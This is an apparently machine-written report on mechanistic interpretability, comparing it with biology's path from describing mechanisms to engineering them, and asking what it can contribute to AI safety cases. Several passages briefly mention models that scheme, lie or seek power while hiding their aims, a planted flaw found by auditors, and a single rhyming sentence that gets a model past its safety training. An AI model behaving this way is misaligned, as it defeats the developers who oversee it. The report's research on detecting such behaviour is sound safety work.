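# From describing AI models to engineering them: what biology's record says about interpretability and safety cases

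## What it means to understand a mechanism, and why AI is compared with biology

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. The models are neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers. Most tests of a model measure what it writes or does. Interpretability researchers look at the numbers inside it while it runs. Many hope this will let developers repair models, design them deliberately and argue that they are safe to use.

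Interpretability researchers often compare their work to that of biologists, who have been explaining living things by their parts for much longer. They usually focus on biology as a science of discovery. But drug companies and bioengineers have also tried to build on those discoveries, often slowly and with well-documented failures, and their record is more directly relevant to whether interpretability can make AI safe.

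### Why people say that models are grown

Unlike an ordinary program, a neural network doesn't follow instructions that somebody wrote. Developers choose an architecture (how many layers of simple units, and how the layers connect), training data and a measure of error. A training algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time to reduce the error, so nobody picks the value of any particular weight. For a language model, the error at first measures how badly it predicted the next word or piece of a word.

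*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes AI models as "grown", a word he borrows from Chris Olah, who started much of this research. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likens training to raising a plant, where the gardener picks the species, the water and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape.

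Comparing a neural network to a plant that someone has grown correctly suggests that the network has no blueprint, but it is somewhat misleading about how much we can inspect. No gardener can examine a plant as completely as anyone with a network's file can read its weights. Every weight can be read exactly, but the weights mean nothing on their own.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

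Each unit in a network, or "neuron", takes a value for each input. Examining neurons one at a time sometimes reveals what each one responds to. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found neurons for curves and for dog heads in InceptionV1, an image classifier, but they also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They explain this by superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but for exponentially many at nearly right angles. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same image, the overlap does little harm.

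So the useful unit is usually a pattern across neurons. A *feature* is a pattern of activity inside a model that stands for something, such as a topic or an intention. (Researchers also use the word for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for, a confusion that Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, try to clear up. Here it always means the pattern.)

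To find features, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train to split the first one's activity into many rarely active features. In the basic version, if $x$ is the list of neuron values at some layer, the autoencoder computes a much longer list $f$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many active entries in $f$. Each entry of $f$ is then a candidate feature. The formula doesn't ensure that an entry makes sense to a person, so researchers, or another AI model, have to look at the inputs that activate it and guess a label. Amodei reports more than 30 million features from one mid-sized model, Claude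 3 Sonnet, and suspects that even a small model holds a billion concepts or more.

A *circuit* is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out a computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the standard small example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". They traced the steps using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that replaces part of the network's own calculation. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer.

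The researchers then suppressed the Dallas features, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, so even in this clear case the two-step route is only part of the mechanism.

### Four levels of understanding

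Whether Lindsey and colleagues understand how the model finds state capitals depends on what "understand" means. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as better control or design. This definition is sensible, but it covers several achievements, and researchers can reach some without the others. The four levels below separate them. They are this report's working scale, and the field has no agreed one.

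1. Describe: name the parts of a mechanism and say how they interact.
2. Predict: work out from the description what the system will do in new conditions.
3. Change: intervene on the mechanism and get the intended change in behaviour.
4. Design: make a system that works as intended.

People do not always reach these levels in order. Breeders changed crops for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. The Dallas work reaches the third level for a handful of sentences, but it does not show how to train a model that gets its geography right.

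The *lac* operon, a group of genes in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, shows how far apart the levels can be. It is a good test because it is about as well studied as any mechanism in biology. According to *Diauxic Inhibition*, the French biologist Jacques Monod discovered in 1940 that bacteria can grow in two phases, first using up a preferred sugar and then, after a pause, switching to another. Monod and François Jacob published their explanation in June 1961, which *The Operon as a Conundrum of Gene Dynamics and Biochemical Constraints* treats as the start of a new scientific era, and they won the Nobel Prize in 1965.

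Three neighbouring genes carry the instructions for proteins that handle lactose, including an enzyme that breaks it down and a permease that brings it into the cell. Without lactose, a protein called the *lac* repressor binds to the DNA in front of the genes and blocks them. When lactose is present, the cell turns some of it into a related sugar, which binds to the repressor and weakens its hold on the DNA. A second protein, CRP, increases the genes' activity when glucose is scarce. Textbooks summarise this as a logical AND, in which the genes switch on if there is lactose and no glucose.

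Treating the gene as a logic gate predicts its response only roughly. *Plasticity of the cis-Regulatory Input Function of a Gene* (Mayo, Setty and colleagues, 2006) reports measurements in living cells that place the response between AND and OR, with four distinct levels of output where a pure gate would have two. The response also depends on the cell's history. A low dose of an artificial inducer has no effect on a fresh culture, but it keeps some already active cells active because the permease they have made keeps concentrating the inducer inside them. *Waddington's Landscapes in the Bacterial World* dates that finding to more than six decades ago.

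Growth rate also shifts the threshold. In one experiment, growing cells needed several hundred molecules of the *lac* proteins to switch on, while in another, any amount was enough for cells that had stopped growing. *Growth rate controls the sensitivity of gene regulatory circuits* reconciles the two results. *Diversity in lac Operon Regulation among Diverse Escherichia coli Isolates* compared 21 natural strains and two laboratory ones and found that the response varied substantially from strain to strain. The 1961 model was right about the parts and their connections, but it left out quantities and conditions on which the predictions depend.

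Biologists found it easier to change the system, at least in one way. They put the gene they want behind the *lac* switch, add an inducer, and the bacteria make the protein. *Mechanistic aspects of IPTG (isopropylthio-β-galactoside) transport across the cytoplasmic membrane* notes that production systems that go back to this work still make peptide medicines. The switch leaks a little even when off, which suits the bacterium but can burden or poison a production strain. Gatti-Lafranconi, Dijkman and colleagues (2013) set out to reduce this problem in *A single mutation in the core domain of the lac repressor*.

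Changing the switch itself to match a chosen design was harder. Mayo and colleagues made variants with three to nine mutations each and got AND-like gates, OR-like gates and switches that respond mostly to one input. Their mathematical model showed that mutations of this kind could not produce ten of the 16 possible two-input gates. The researchers also could not always predict a mutation's effect from the DNA sequence. Some changes that should have strengthened a binding site seemed to weaken it, and they concluded that such cases call for an empirical search.

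In *Expanding the toolkit of LacI/GalR chimeras*, Gray, O'Neil and colleagues (2026) designed new repressors by fusing the DNA-binding part of the *lac* repressor to the sensing parts of five related proteins, so that each would respond to a different sugar or similar molecule. Many of the first versions hardly worked. One gave a reading of about 12,800 units when the gene should have been off and about 21,200 when it should have been on. The team then randomly mutated the linker between the two parts, at positions where mutations had helped before, and screened bacterial colonies for improvement. After screening about 1,800 colonies, they had a mutated version of that repressor that gave 100 units off and about 11,400 on.

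Four of the five designs yielded something useful in this way. The team dropped the fifth after about 5,000 colonies. One of the four worked in reverse, binding DNA more tightly in the presence of the molecule that loosens its parent's binding.

Other work on the repressor is similar. In *Design and application of a lactulose biosensor*, researchers used the protein's crystal structure to choose four positions to mutate, then screened about a million mutants. One reason for screening, according to *Ligand-specific changes in conformational flexibility mediate long-range allostery in the lac repressor*, is that the effects of mutations far from the site of action are hard to predict in proteins of this kind.

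*Evo-Inspired Engineering of Radical Phenotypes and Emergent Traits* credits the operon work with opening the way to the first wave of synthetic biology, which came decades later but well before 2026. Part of the wait was for tools, since nobody in 1961 could read or write DNA at will. This was therefore not a 65-year delay caused by ignorance. Engineers' current practice is stronger evidence than the gap. They now have the tools, the structures and six decades of data, and they still use the mechanism to decide where to look, then screen candidates.

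### What interpretability took from biology

AI research first borrowed from biology with the word "neuron", but Olah and colleagues turned the borrowing into a research programme. *Zoom In*, the first paper in their "Circuits" series, took the microscope as its model. It made three speculative claims about networks in imitation of three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, although Olah and colleagues knew that Schwann's third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The paper claimed that features are the basic units of networks, that features connect into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur across models. They had only anecdotal evidence for this last claim but recognised its importance, asking whether it would still make sense to study cells in general if every species had entirely different cell parts.

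They also wanted interpretability to be a natural science that makes small, falsifiable claims about a network, as a biologist might about an organism. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Their best example was a set of curve detectors in InceptionV1. After working out how the detectors function, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Building a replacement this way is a demanding test of a description, but the result is still a copy of something training had already found, so it does not count as design in the sense above.

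In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue on philosophical grounds that researchers should investigate sufficiently complex AI systems as they would organisms, using the discovery strategies of the life sciences. These are decomposition (splitting a behaviour into sub-functions), localization (assigning each sub-function to a part) and recomposition (building the system back up). They want this for safety, because nobody can test every input.

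Their example is CLIP, an image model that labelled an apple a phone after someone stuck a note reading "phone" on it. They argue that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness, but that the discovery of neurons that respond to both images and written words made it easy to explain and predict. Explanation and prediction are the first two levels, and building a CLIP without the weakness would take further work.

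Lindsey and colleagues extended the comparison to language models. They write that training is a simple process that produces intricate models, much as evolution produces intricate organisms. They warn against taking the likeness between features and cells too literally, because cells are well defined and features so far are not. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

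Not everyone thinks biology is the right model. *Interpretability through two lenses* criticizes the search for features for producing millions of new objects to interpret, and proposes looking instead for a few simple laws, as physicists did when they described a gas by its pressure and temperature. One commenter replied that if a single rhyming sentence can get a model past its safety training, a theory that averages over millions of parameters will miss the event that matters. The commenter's argument seems stronger for safety purposes, though a general law could still help with design.

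### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and offshore oil have long written them. Each makes a claim, for instance that a coding assistant will not sabotage the software of the company that uses it. The evidence may be behavioural (what the model did in tests) or white-box (what its internal activity or weights reveal). An argument, which includes the assumptions, connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose researchers searched the model for features related to sabotage and found none. This supports the claim only if the search would probably have found any that existed.

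A clean result is less reassuring when the search is likely to miss a dangerous model. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer starts with a 10% suspicion that the model is dangerous, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search catches 30% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the suspicion only to about 7%. If it catches 99%, the suspicion falls to about 0.1%. Lindsey and colleagues put their own 2025 methods closer to the weaker search. They wrote that, in a safety case, failing to find problems would justify only a "very modest update", because there was a significant chance that they had missed the problem.

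In the *lac* operon, a correct description came decades before anyone could design with the parts, and design still relies on trial and error. A developer who screens repressors can discard the colonies that fail, but one who releases an AI model has to vouch for what it will do in situations nobody tested. If description usually comes before design in this way, what may a safety case assume about interpretability?

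## The case that full understanding is possible and can come faster than in biology

Some interpretability researchers think the gap between describing an AI model's mechanisms and designing with them will be much shorter than the decades it took for the *lac* operon. A neural network is a file, so researchers can inspect all of it and copy it exactly, and biologists could do neither with a cell. If poor access caused most of biology's delay, interpretability could move much faster and might even reach a full understanding of a model, which nobody has of a cell.

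### Why some researchers still aim for full understanding

Amodei starts from the problem that if training has made a model deceptive, asking it is a poor way to find out, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He wants an "MRI for AI", a test that doesn't rely on the model's answers and would probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses that people could exploit to misuse the model. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after prescribing a drug.

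In April 2025 he bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years. He also said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which is now weeks away. His confidence came mainly from the recent pace of the work. He wrote that a year earlier nobody could trace a model's reasoning or pick out millions of concepts inside it. He also cited an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some of them using interpretability tools. But he conceded that even a complete list of concepts and circuits would not by itself make a model safer.

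A scan of this kind could fall well short of full understanding, since doctors find tumours without knowing everything about the cells in them. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, for two reasons. First, some hypotheses are very hard to tell apart by looking only at behaviour, such as whether a model is scheming (hiding aims that its developers would not accept). Second, future AI will probably look very different from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. This second reason matters a great deal for safety cases, which have to cover situations that nobody has tested.

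Gao cites simpler explanations as evidence of progress. To explain one simple behaviour in 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, and the explanation left out the model's neurons. By late 2025, Gao's team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person could often fully understand the result in a day.

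The comparison somewhat favors the newer work, as Gao admits, because the team trained new models from scratch to have few connections. Even in those models, neurons picked at random were much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest measures of understanding, which Gao takes as a sign that the field has good measures of progress. The plan is to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and use the lessons from it to attempt the same with GPT-2.

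### The access argument

*On Optimism for Interpretability*, by the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues that AI systems should be easier to understand than living things because researchers have perfect access to them and can experiment on them without limit.

The most obvious advantage over biology is ease of measurement. A researcher who has a model's weights can record every neuron's *activation* (its value) for any input. Biologists mostly measure indirectly. For example, functional MRI tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for the firing of nerve cells. Many ways of reading a cell's contents also destroy the cell.

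AI models can be copied exactly, which removes individual variation. The *lac* switch varied with a bacterium's strain and history. Every copy of a model has the same weights and can start from the same state, so two laboratories can study the same specimen. A researcher can also change one copy and compare it with an unchanged one. Apart from small rounding errors, any difference between them must come from the change. Biologists approximate this with inbred animals and large samples.

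Interventions on a model are also quick and reversible. A researcher can set one neuron to zero, or to the value it had on another input, then undo the change and try the next neuron. In biology, drugs often act on more than their intended target, a gene knockout in a mouse can take months, and many informative experiments cannot be done on people.

The remaining obstacle is labour, because Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and in 2025 researchers were still finding them by hand. Goodfire guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time. But an experiment on a neural network is a program, so AI agents can write it, run it and read the result. They can plan biology experiments too, but the cells still take time to grow.

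Only people who have a model's weights get these advantages. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether methods developed on open models work on models with secret architectures. With that caveat, the argument gives good reason to expect faster progress than in biology. But for years, something other than measurement slowed interpretability.

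### Why superposition seemed to block progress

The main obstacle was superposition, the overlapping storage that *Zoom In* used to explain neurons with several unrelated jobs. Its cost is interference. If each concept is a random direction of length one in a space with $n$ dimensions, the overlap between any two is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. When $k$ other concepts are active at full strength, reading off the one you want picks up an error of about

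$$\sqrt{k/n}.$$

With 4,096 neurons and 40 active concepts, the network gains a lot of storage, and the error is only about 0.1 against a signal of 1.

This makes the network hard to interpret. Many arrangements would work almost equally well, so the concepts that share a neuron are close to arbitrary, and knowing that a neuron responds to cats is little help in predicting what else it responds to. Even a perfect reading of every neuron would only describe mixtures of concepts. Amodei recalls that most neurons in Anthropic's early language models looked like such mixtures. Sparse autoencoders offered a way to separate them, but researchers who use sparse autoencoders are studying an approximation of the network.

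### Cammarata's challenge

Nick Cammarata helped establish this view. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the neuron for cats and cars famous, and now works at Goodfire. In October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. He calls this conclusion a working hypothesis.

He began with the old examples. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese news account of the essay, the cat-and-car neuron detects V-shaped outlines. Researchers had studied it with synthetic images, which a program adjusted until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. The training data held so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images. Cammarata's team kept the synthesis closer to the way real images activate the neuron and looked at what suppressed it. Fox faces and the spray from a fireboat excited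 the neuron, and round shapes suppressed it.

*Zoom In* also showed a car feature apparently spreading into a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there to recover later. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the kind that superposition requires.

His main experiment concerned the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. He blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the problem look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold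 range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size.

In a harsher test, according to Leiphone, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks short of neurons pack unrelated things together, as superposition predicts, this one should have done so. Instead, its ten neurons covered broader categories, and one merged about ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. This seems the most persuasive of his results because the prediction was clear and it failed, though the test covered only one layer of an image classifier.

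He then turned to language models. In an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". They estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and they did not yet understand about 2–4%. By contrast, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

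He calls the audit preliminary. The percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one thing. He says he kept a number in the essay partly because early readers felt lost without one.

Deciding what counts as one thing is harder than Cammarata allows. He thinks a neuron grows during training like a branch sprouting offshoots. His example is a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone describes another chain, from rapeseed flowers through yellow things and dogs in flower fields to broccoli. Given enough links, a clever person can connect almost any two things, so a claim that the things a neuron detects are related needs a test it could fail.

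### How the claim has fared since

The first replies mostly discussed how much the result would mean if it held. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internal workings that anyone understands at below 0.01%. The center has also published AlgZoo, a set of very small networks for testing what a full explanation requires.

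Hilton and Cammarata could both be right. A label describes roughly when a neuron is active, but not how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

In November his colleagues provided tests that a vague label would fail. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few specialised sub-networks. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those sub-networks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

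AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

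These tests are much better than asking whether a label sounds right, but a judge with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the passages it flags. If a neuron is active in one passage in 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is active, about five in six of the judge's positive calls will be false alarms. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

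Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper), so its effect is consistent even though the questions look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a label on any single neuron explains only a little of how the model recalls that fact.

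Superposition may also survive elsewhere in the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The need for compression is greater there than among the neurons, where Linsefors argues the interference would cause too much noise.

The least encouraging result for full understanding is that the number of neurons a model needs on each token tends to grow with its size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if their error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four conventional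 (not mixture-of-experts) families tested, though only 1.4-fold in one of them. Larger models may therefore take far more work to explain, even if their neurons are just as easy to label. inneratom-ai has not yet published its test of the 90% figure.

### What access does not solve

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had compared so many points in the brain that some matched by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

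*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) shows that interpretability has the same problem. Sparse autoencoders and several other standard methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The researchers who ran those methods had complete access and exact measurements, but they made a mistake in inferring what the measurements meant.

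Méloux and colleagues attribute much of the problem to identifiability. If several different mechanisms would produce the same measurements, collecting more of those measurements can't show which one is real. Suppose a model can reach an answer by either of two routes. If a researcher switches off only one route at a time, the answer never changes, so neither route seems to matter, even though the model needs at least one of them. Real networks do something similar. One commenter on Gao's post lost confidence in rigorous explanations partly because of "self-repair", in which other parts of a network make up for one that a researcher has disabled.

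Access does make such mistakes easier to catch. Anyone can run the same method on a network with random weights to see whether it still finds something, and Tigges and colleagues similarly compared their neurons with random directions. Neuroscientists had no control this easy to run. As late as 2020, research groups were getting different answers to the same question from the same brain-scan data. Interpretability researchers should get through their own period of false discoveries faster than neuroscientists did.

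Access seems less helpful for finding behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. testingthewaters recalls that an early aim of the field was to anticipate problems outside the training data. Agents describe neurons using the text they have, which may not show a role that a neuron plays only rarely. Average error is also a poor measure here, because removing the neurons responsible for dangerous behaviour in one conversation in a million would barely change it.

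The same commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is unattainable, because answering any question about a model with certainty means ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. Gao concedes that it might be impossible but thinks the benefits justify trying. Checking every interaction would be difficult because the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token form about 41 billion pairs, not counting groups of three or more. AI agents make each experiment easy to run, but to choose which experiments to do, they would still need some theory of how the parts combine.

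## The case that complex systems cannot be engineered from their parts

Some sceptics doubt that anyone will find a usable theory of how a model's parts combine, however many experiments AI agents run. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare large AI models to the weather and the human mind. Meteorologists do not track every air molecule, and few psychologists try to explain a person's actions by adding up the contributions of individual neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers who start from a model's neurons and circuits are working at the wrong scale.

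### Why the parts may not add up

They call such systems complex, meaning that countless weak, nonlinear connections join a huge number of components. (In a nonlinear system, the effect of two changes made together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.) Complex systems have *emergent* properties, which appear at a certain level of complexity and are absent with fewer of the same components.

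Weak connections can matter a lot if there are enough of them. Suppose a behaviour depends on 10,000 parts that each contribute one unit, and that every pair of parts contributes an extra thousandth of a unit. There are about 50 million pairs, so the interactions add 50,000 units to the parts' 10,000, and someone who studied the parts one at a time would miss most of the behaviour. But if each contribution is as likely to be negative as positive, they mostly cancel out, and the parts typically add up to about 100 units and the pairs to only about 7. So how much a part-by-part description leaves out depends on whether the interactions add up or cancel out, as well as on how many there are. Training could well make them add up, because it adjusts all the weights towards one goal.

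Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that any explanation could be short enough to use. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

A counting argument partly supports this case. There are $2^{8000}$ possible texts of one kilobyte and $2^{8 \times 10^{12}}$ possible files of one terabyte, so almost no one-terabyte file has an exact one-kilobyte description. But trained weights are not a random file. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a pendulum, whose position over time would fill a long table but can be reproduced from an equation and the starting conditions. A network that does well on new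 data must have picked up some regularities of this kind, so some compression is possible.

Compression does not guarantee understanding, though, since a zip file is no easier to read than the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture.

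A paragraph also seems too strict a limit for an explanation of a model. Nobody can keep the whole design of an airliner in mind, so engineers spread it over many documents and look up what they need. An explanation of a model could be just as long, provided the pages a reader skips don't change the meaning of the pages they read.

The most important objection for safety is that a summary leaves out unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that much of a model's complexity is there to handle these cases, which no simple rule gets right, and that risks often arise in them. If a model had 100 million conversations a day, an explanation that correctly predicted 99.9% of them would still be wrong about 100,000, and people trying to misuse the model would look for those.

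Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with past failures. In a 2021 study, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found a convincing pattern that vanished when they tried a different set of sentences. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, seemed to use for one task. The components did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format. The essay also cites DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders and calls the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent".

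The complaint about months of labour is out of date, because AI agents can now do much of this work. The change of format is still a serious problem for a safety case.

### The top-down alternative

Hendrycks and Hiscott want developers to spend less on mechanistic work and start from higher-level properties, such as honesty. They favour *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them. In a simple version, researchers record the activity $h$ of one layer while the model handles honest and dishonest statements. They subtract one average from the other to get a direction $v$, and add some multiple of it while the model runs:

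$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{h}_{\text{dishonest}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The method does not require knowing which circuits produce or use the honesty. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part. They report that the method has made models more honest, more resistant to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

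Representation engineering is closer to mechanistic interpretability than the essay's title suggests. Other researchers would call a pattern across neurons that stands for honesty a feature, and the main difference is that Hendrycks and Hiscott don't try to trace the circuit. Their objection about rare cases also applies to their own method. A direction averaged over many examples is also a summary, so it may work well on ordinary lies but miss an unusual one.

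### A radio and a microprocessor

One way to check a method is to try it on something people already understand. Lazebnik (2002) did this as a thought experiment in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, and he had come to suspect that the more facts they collected, the less they understood. He imagined them trying to repair a broken transistor radio, knowing only that it was a box that should play music.

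They buy many working radios, open them, sort the hundred or so components by shape and colour, and then remove components one at a time. Someone finds that removing a certain wire stops the music, traces the wire to a long extendable rod and names the rod the Most Important Component. A graduate student in another laboratory shows that a radio can work without the rod but needs a graphite object, which becomes the Really Important Component. The camps argue until someone notices a switch that determines which component the radio needs.

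Eventually the biologists have a complete catalogue of parts, connections and the effects of removing them. They can use it to repair the radio if a part has visibly burnt out, but it hardly helps if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because a badly tuned part looks the same as a well-tuned one.

An engineer could fix the radio, and Lazebnik thinks this is because engineers have a better language for describing it. A circuit diagram gives the type and value of every component according to fixed rules, so any trained person can calculate what the circuit should do. Biologists' diagrams connect proteins with arrows and leave out the quantities, much as the textbook account of the *lac* operon does. But Lazebnik argues that things look complex when people don't understand them, and he does not think cells are too complex for engineering methods. He also argues that an approach that fails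 on a radio is unlikely to do better on a cell.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a similar test on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulated copy to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of an animal and studied the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

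They first damaged the chip one transistor at a time, forcing each to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and the other 1,565 made no difference. The transistors only carry out small general operations, such as parts of an addition, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that some are special Donkey Kong transistors.

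Recording the chip's activity was also misleading. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions showed rhythms like those in a brain, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for inferring which regions influence each other found some real connections but got others wrong.

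The best results came from recording all the transistors at once and reducing their activity to six patterns over time. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But the analysis did not reveal the steps that computing students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that adds them.

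This is strong evidence that complete data is not enough for understanding, and it weakens the argument from access. Jonas and Kording could read and change anything on the chip, yet they were still far from an explanation. The result is weaker evidence against interpretability, because they blamed their methods. They thought they would have done better if they had known to look for adders or could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. Interpretability researchers have this kind of control, since they can give a model any input they like, but they usually have less idea of what to look for.

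The radio and the chip contain designs that people could understand because people designed them, so neither test can show whether a trained network contains such a design.

Brains are a fairer comparison in this respect. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), the Harvard neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky recalls studying how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. He could follow signals from one group of cells to the next and break a complex computation into a series of simpler ones. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, was much harder. He writes that neuroscientists have struggled to explain many complex behaviours mechanistically, and that they may need a new idea of what counts as understanding.

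One of his own experiments shows how easily researchers can be wrong about what a part does. Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015) reports that rats with damage to the motor cortex performed the tasks they had learned exactly as before, although they needed the region to learn new ones. He and nearly everyone else in the field had assumed that learned movements originate in that region. Researchers later found that silencing a pathway from the thalamus, a structure deeper in the brain, made the rats lose such skills. More experiments on the parts therefore helped correct the original idea.

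Language models seem to contain mechanisms of both kinds. The circuit that links Dallas to Austin splits into steps, much as birdsong does, but Lindsey and colleagues found no such clear account for most of the prompts they tried.

### Cars and elephants

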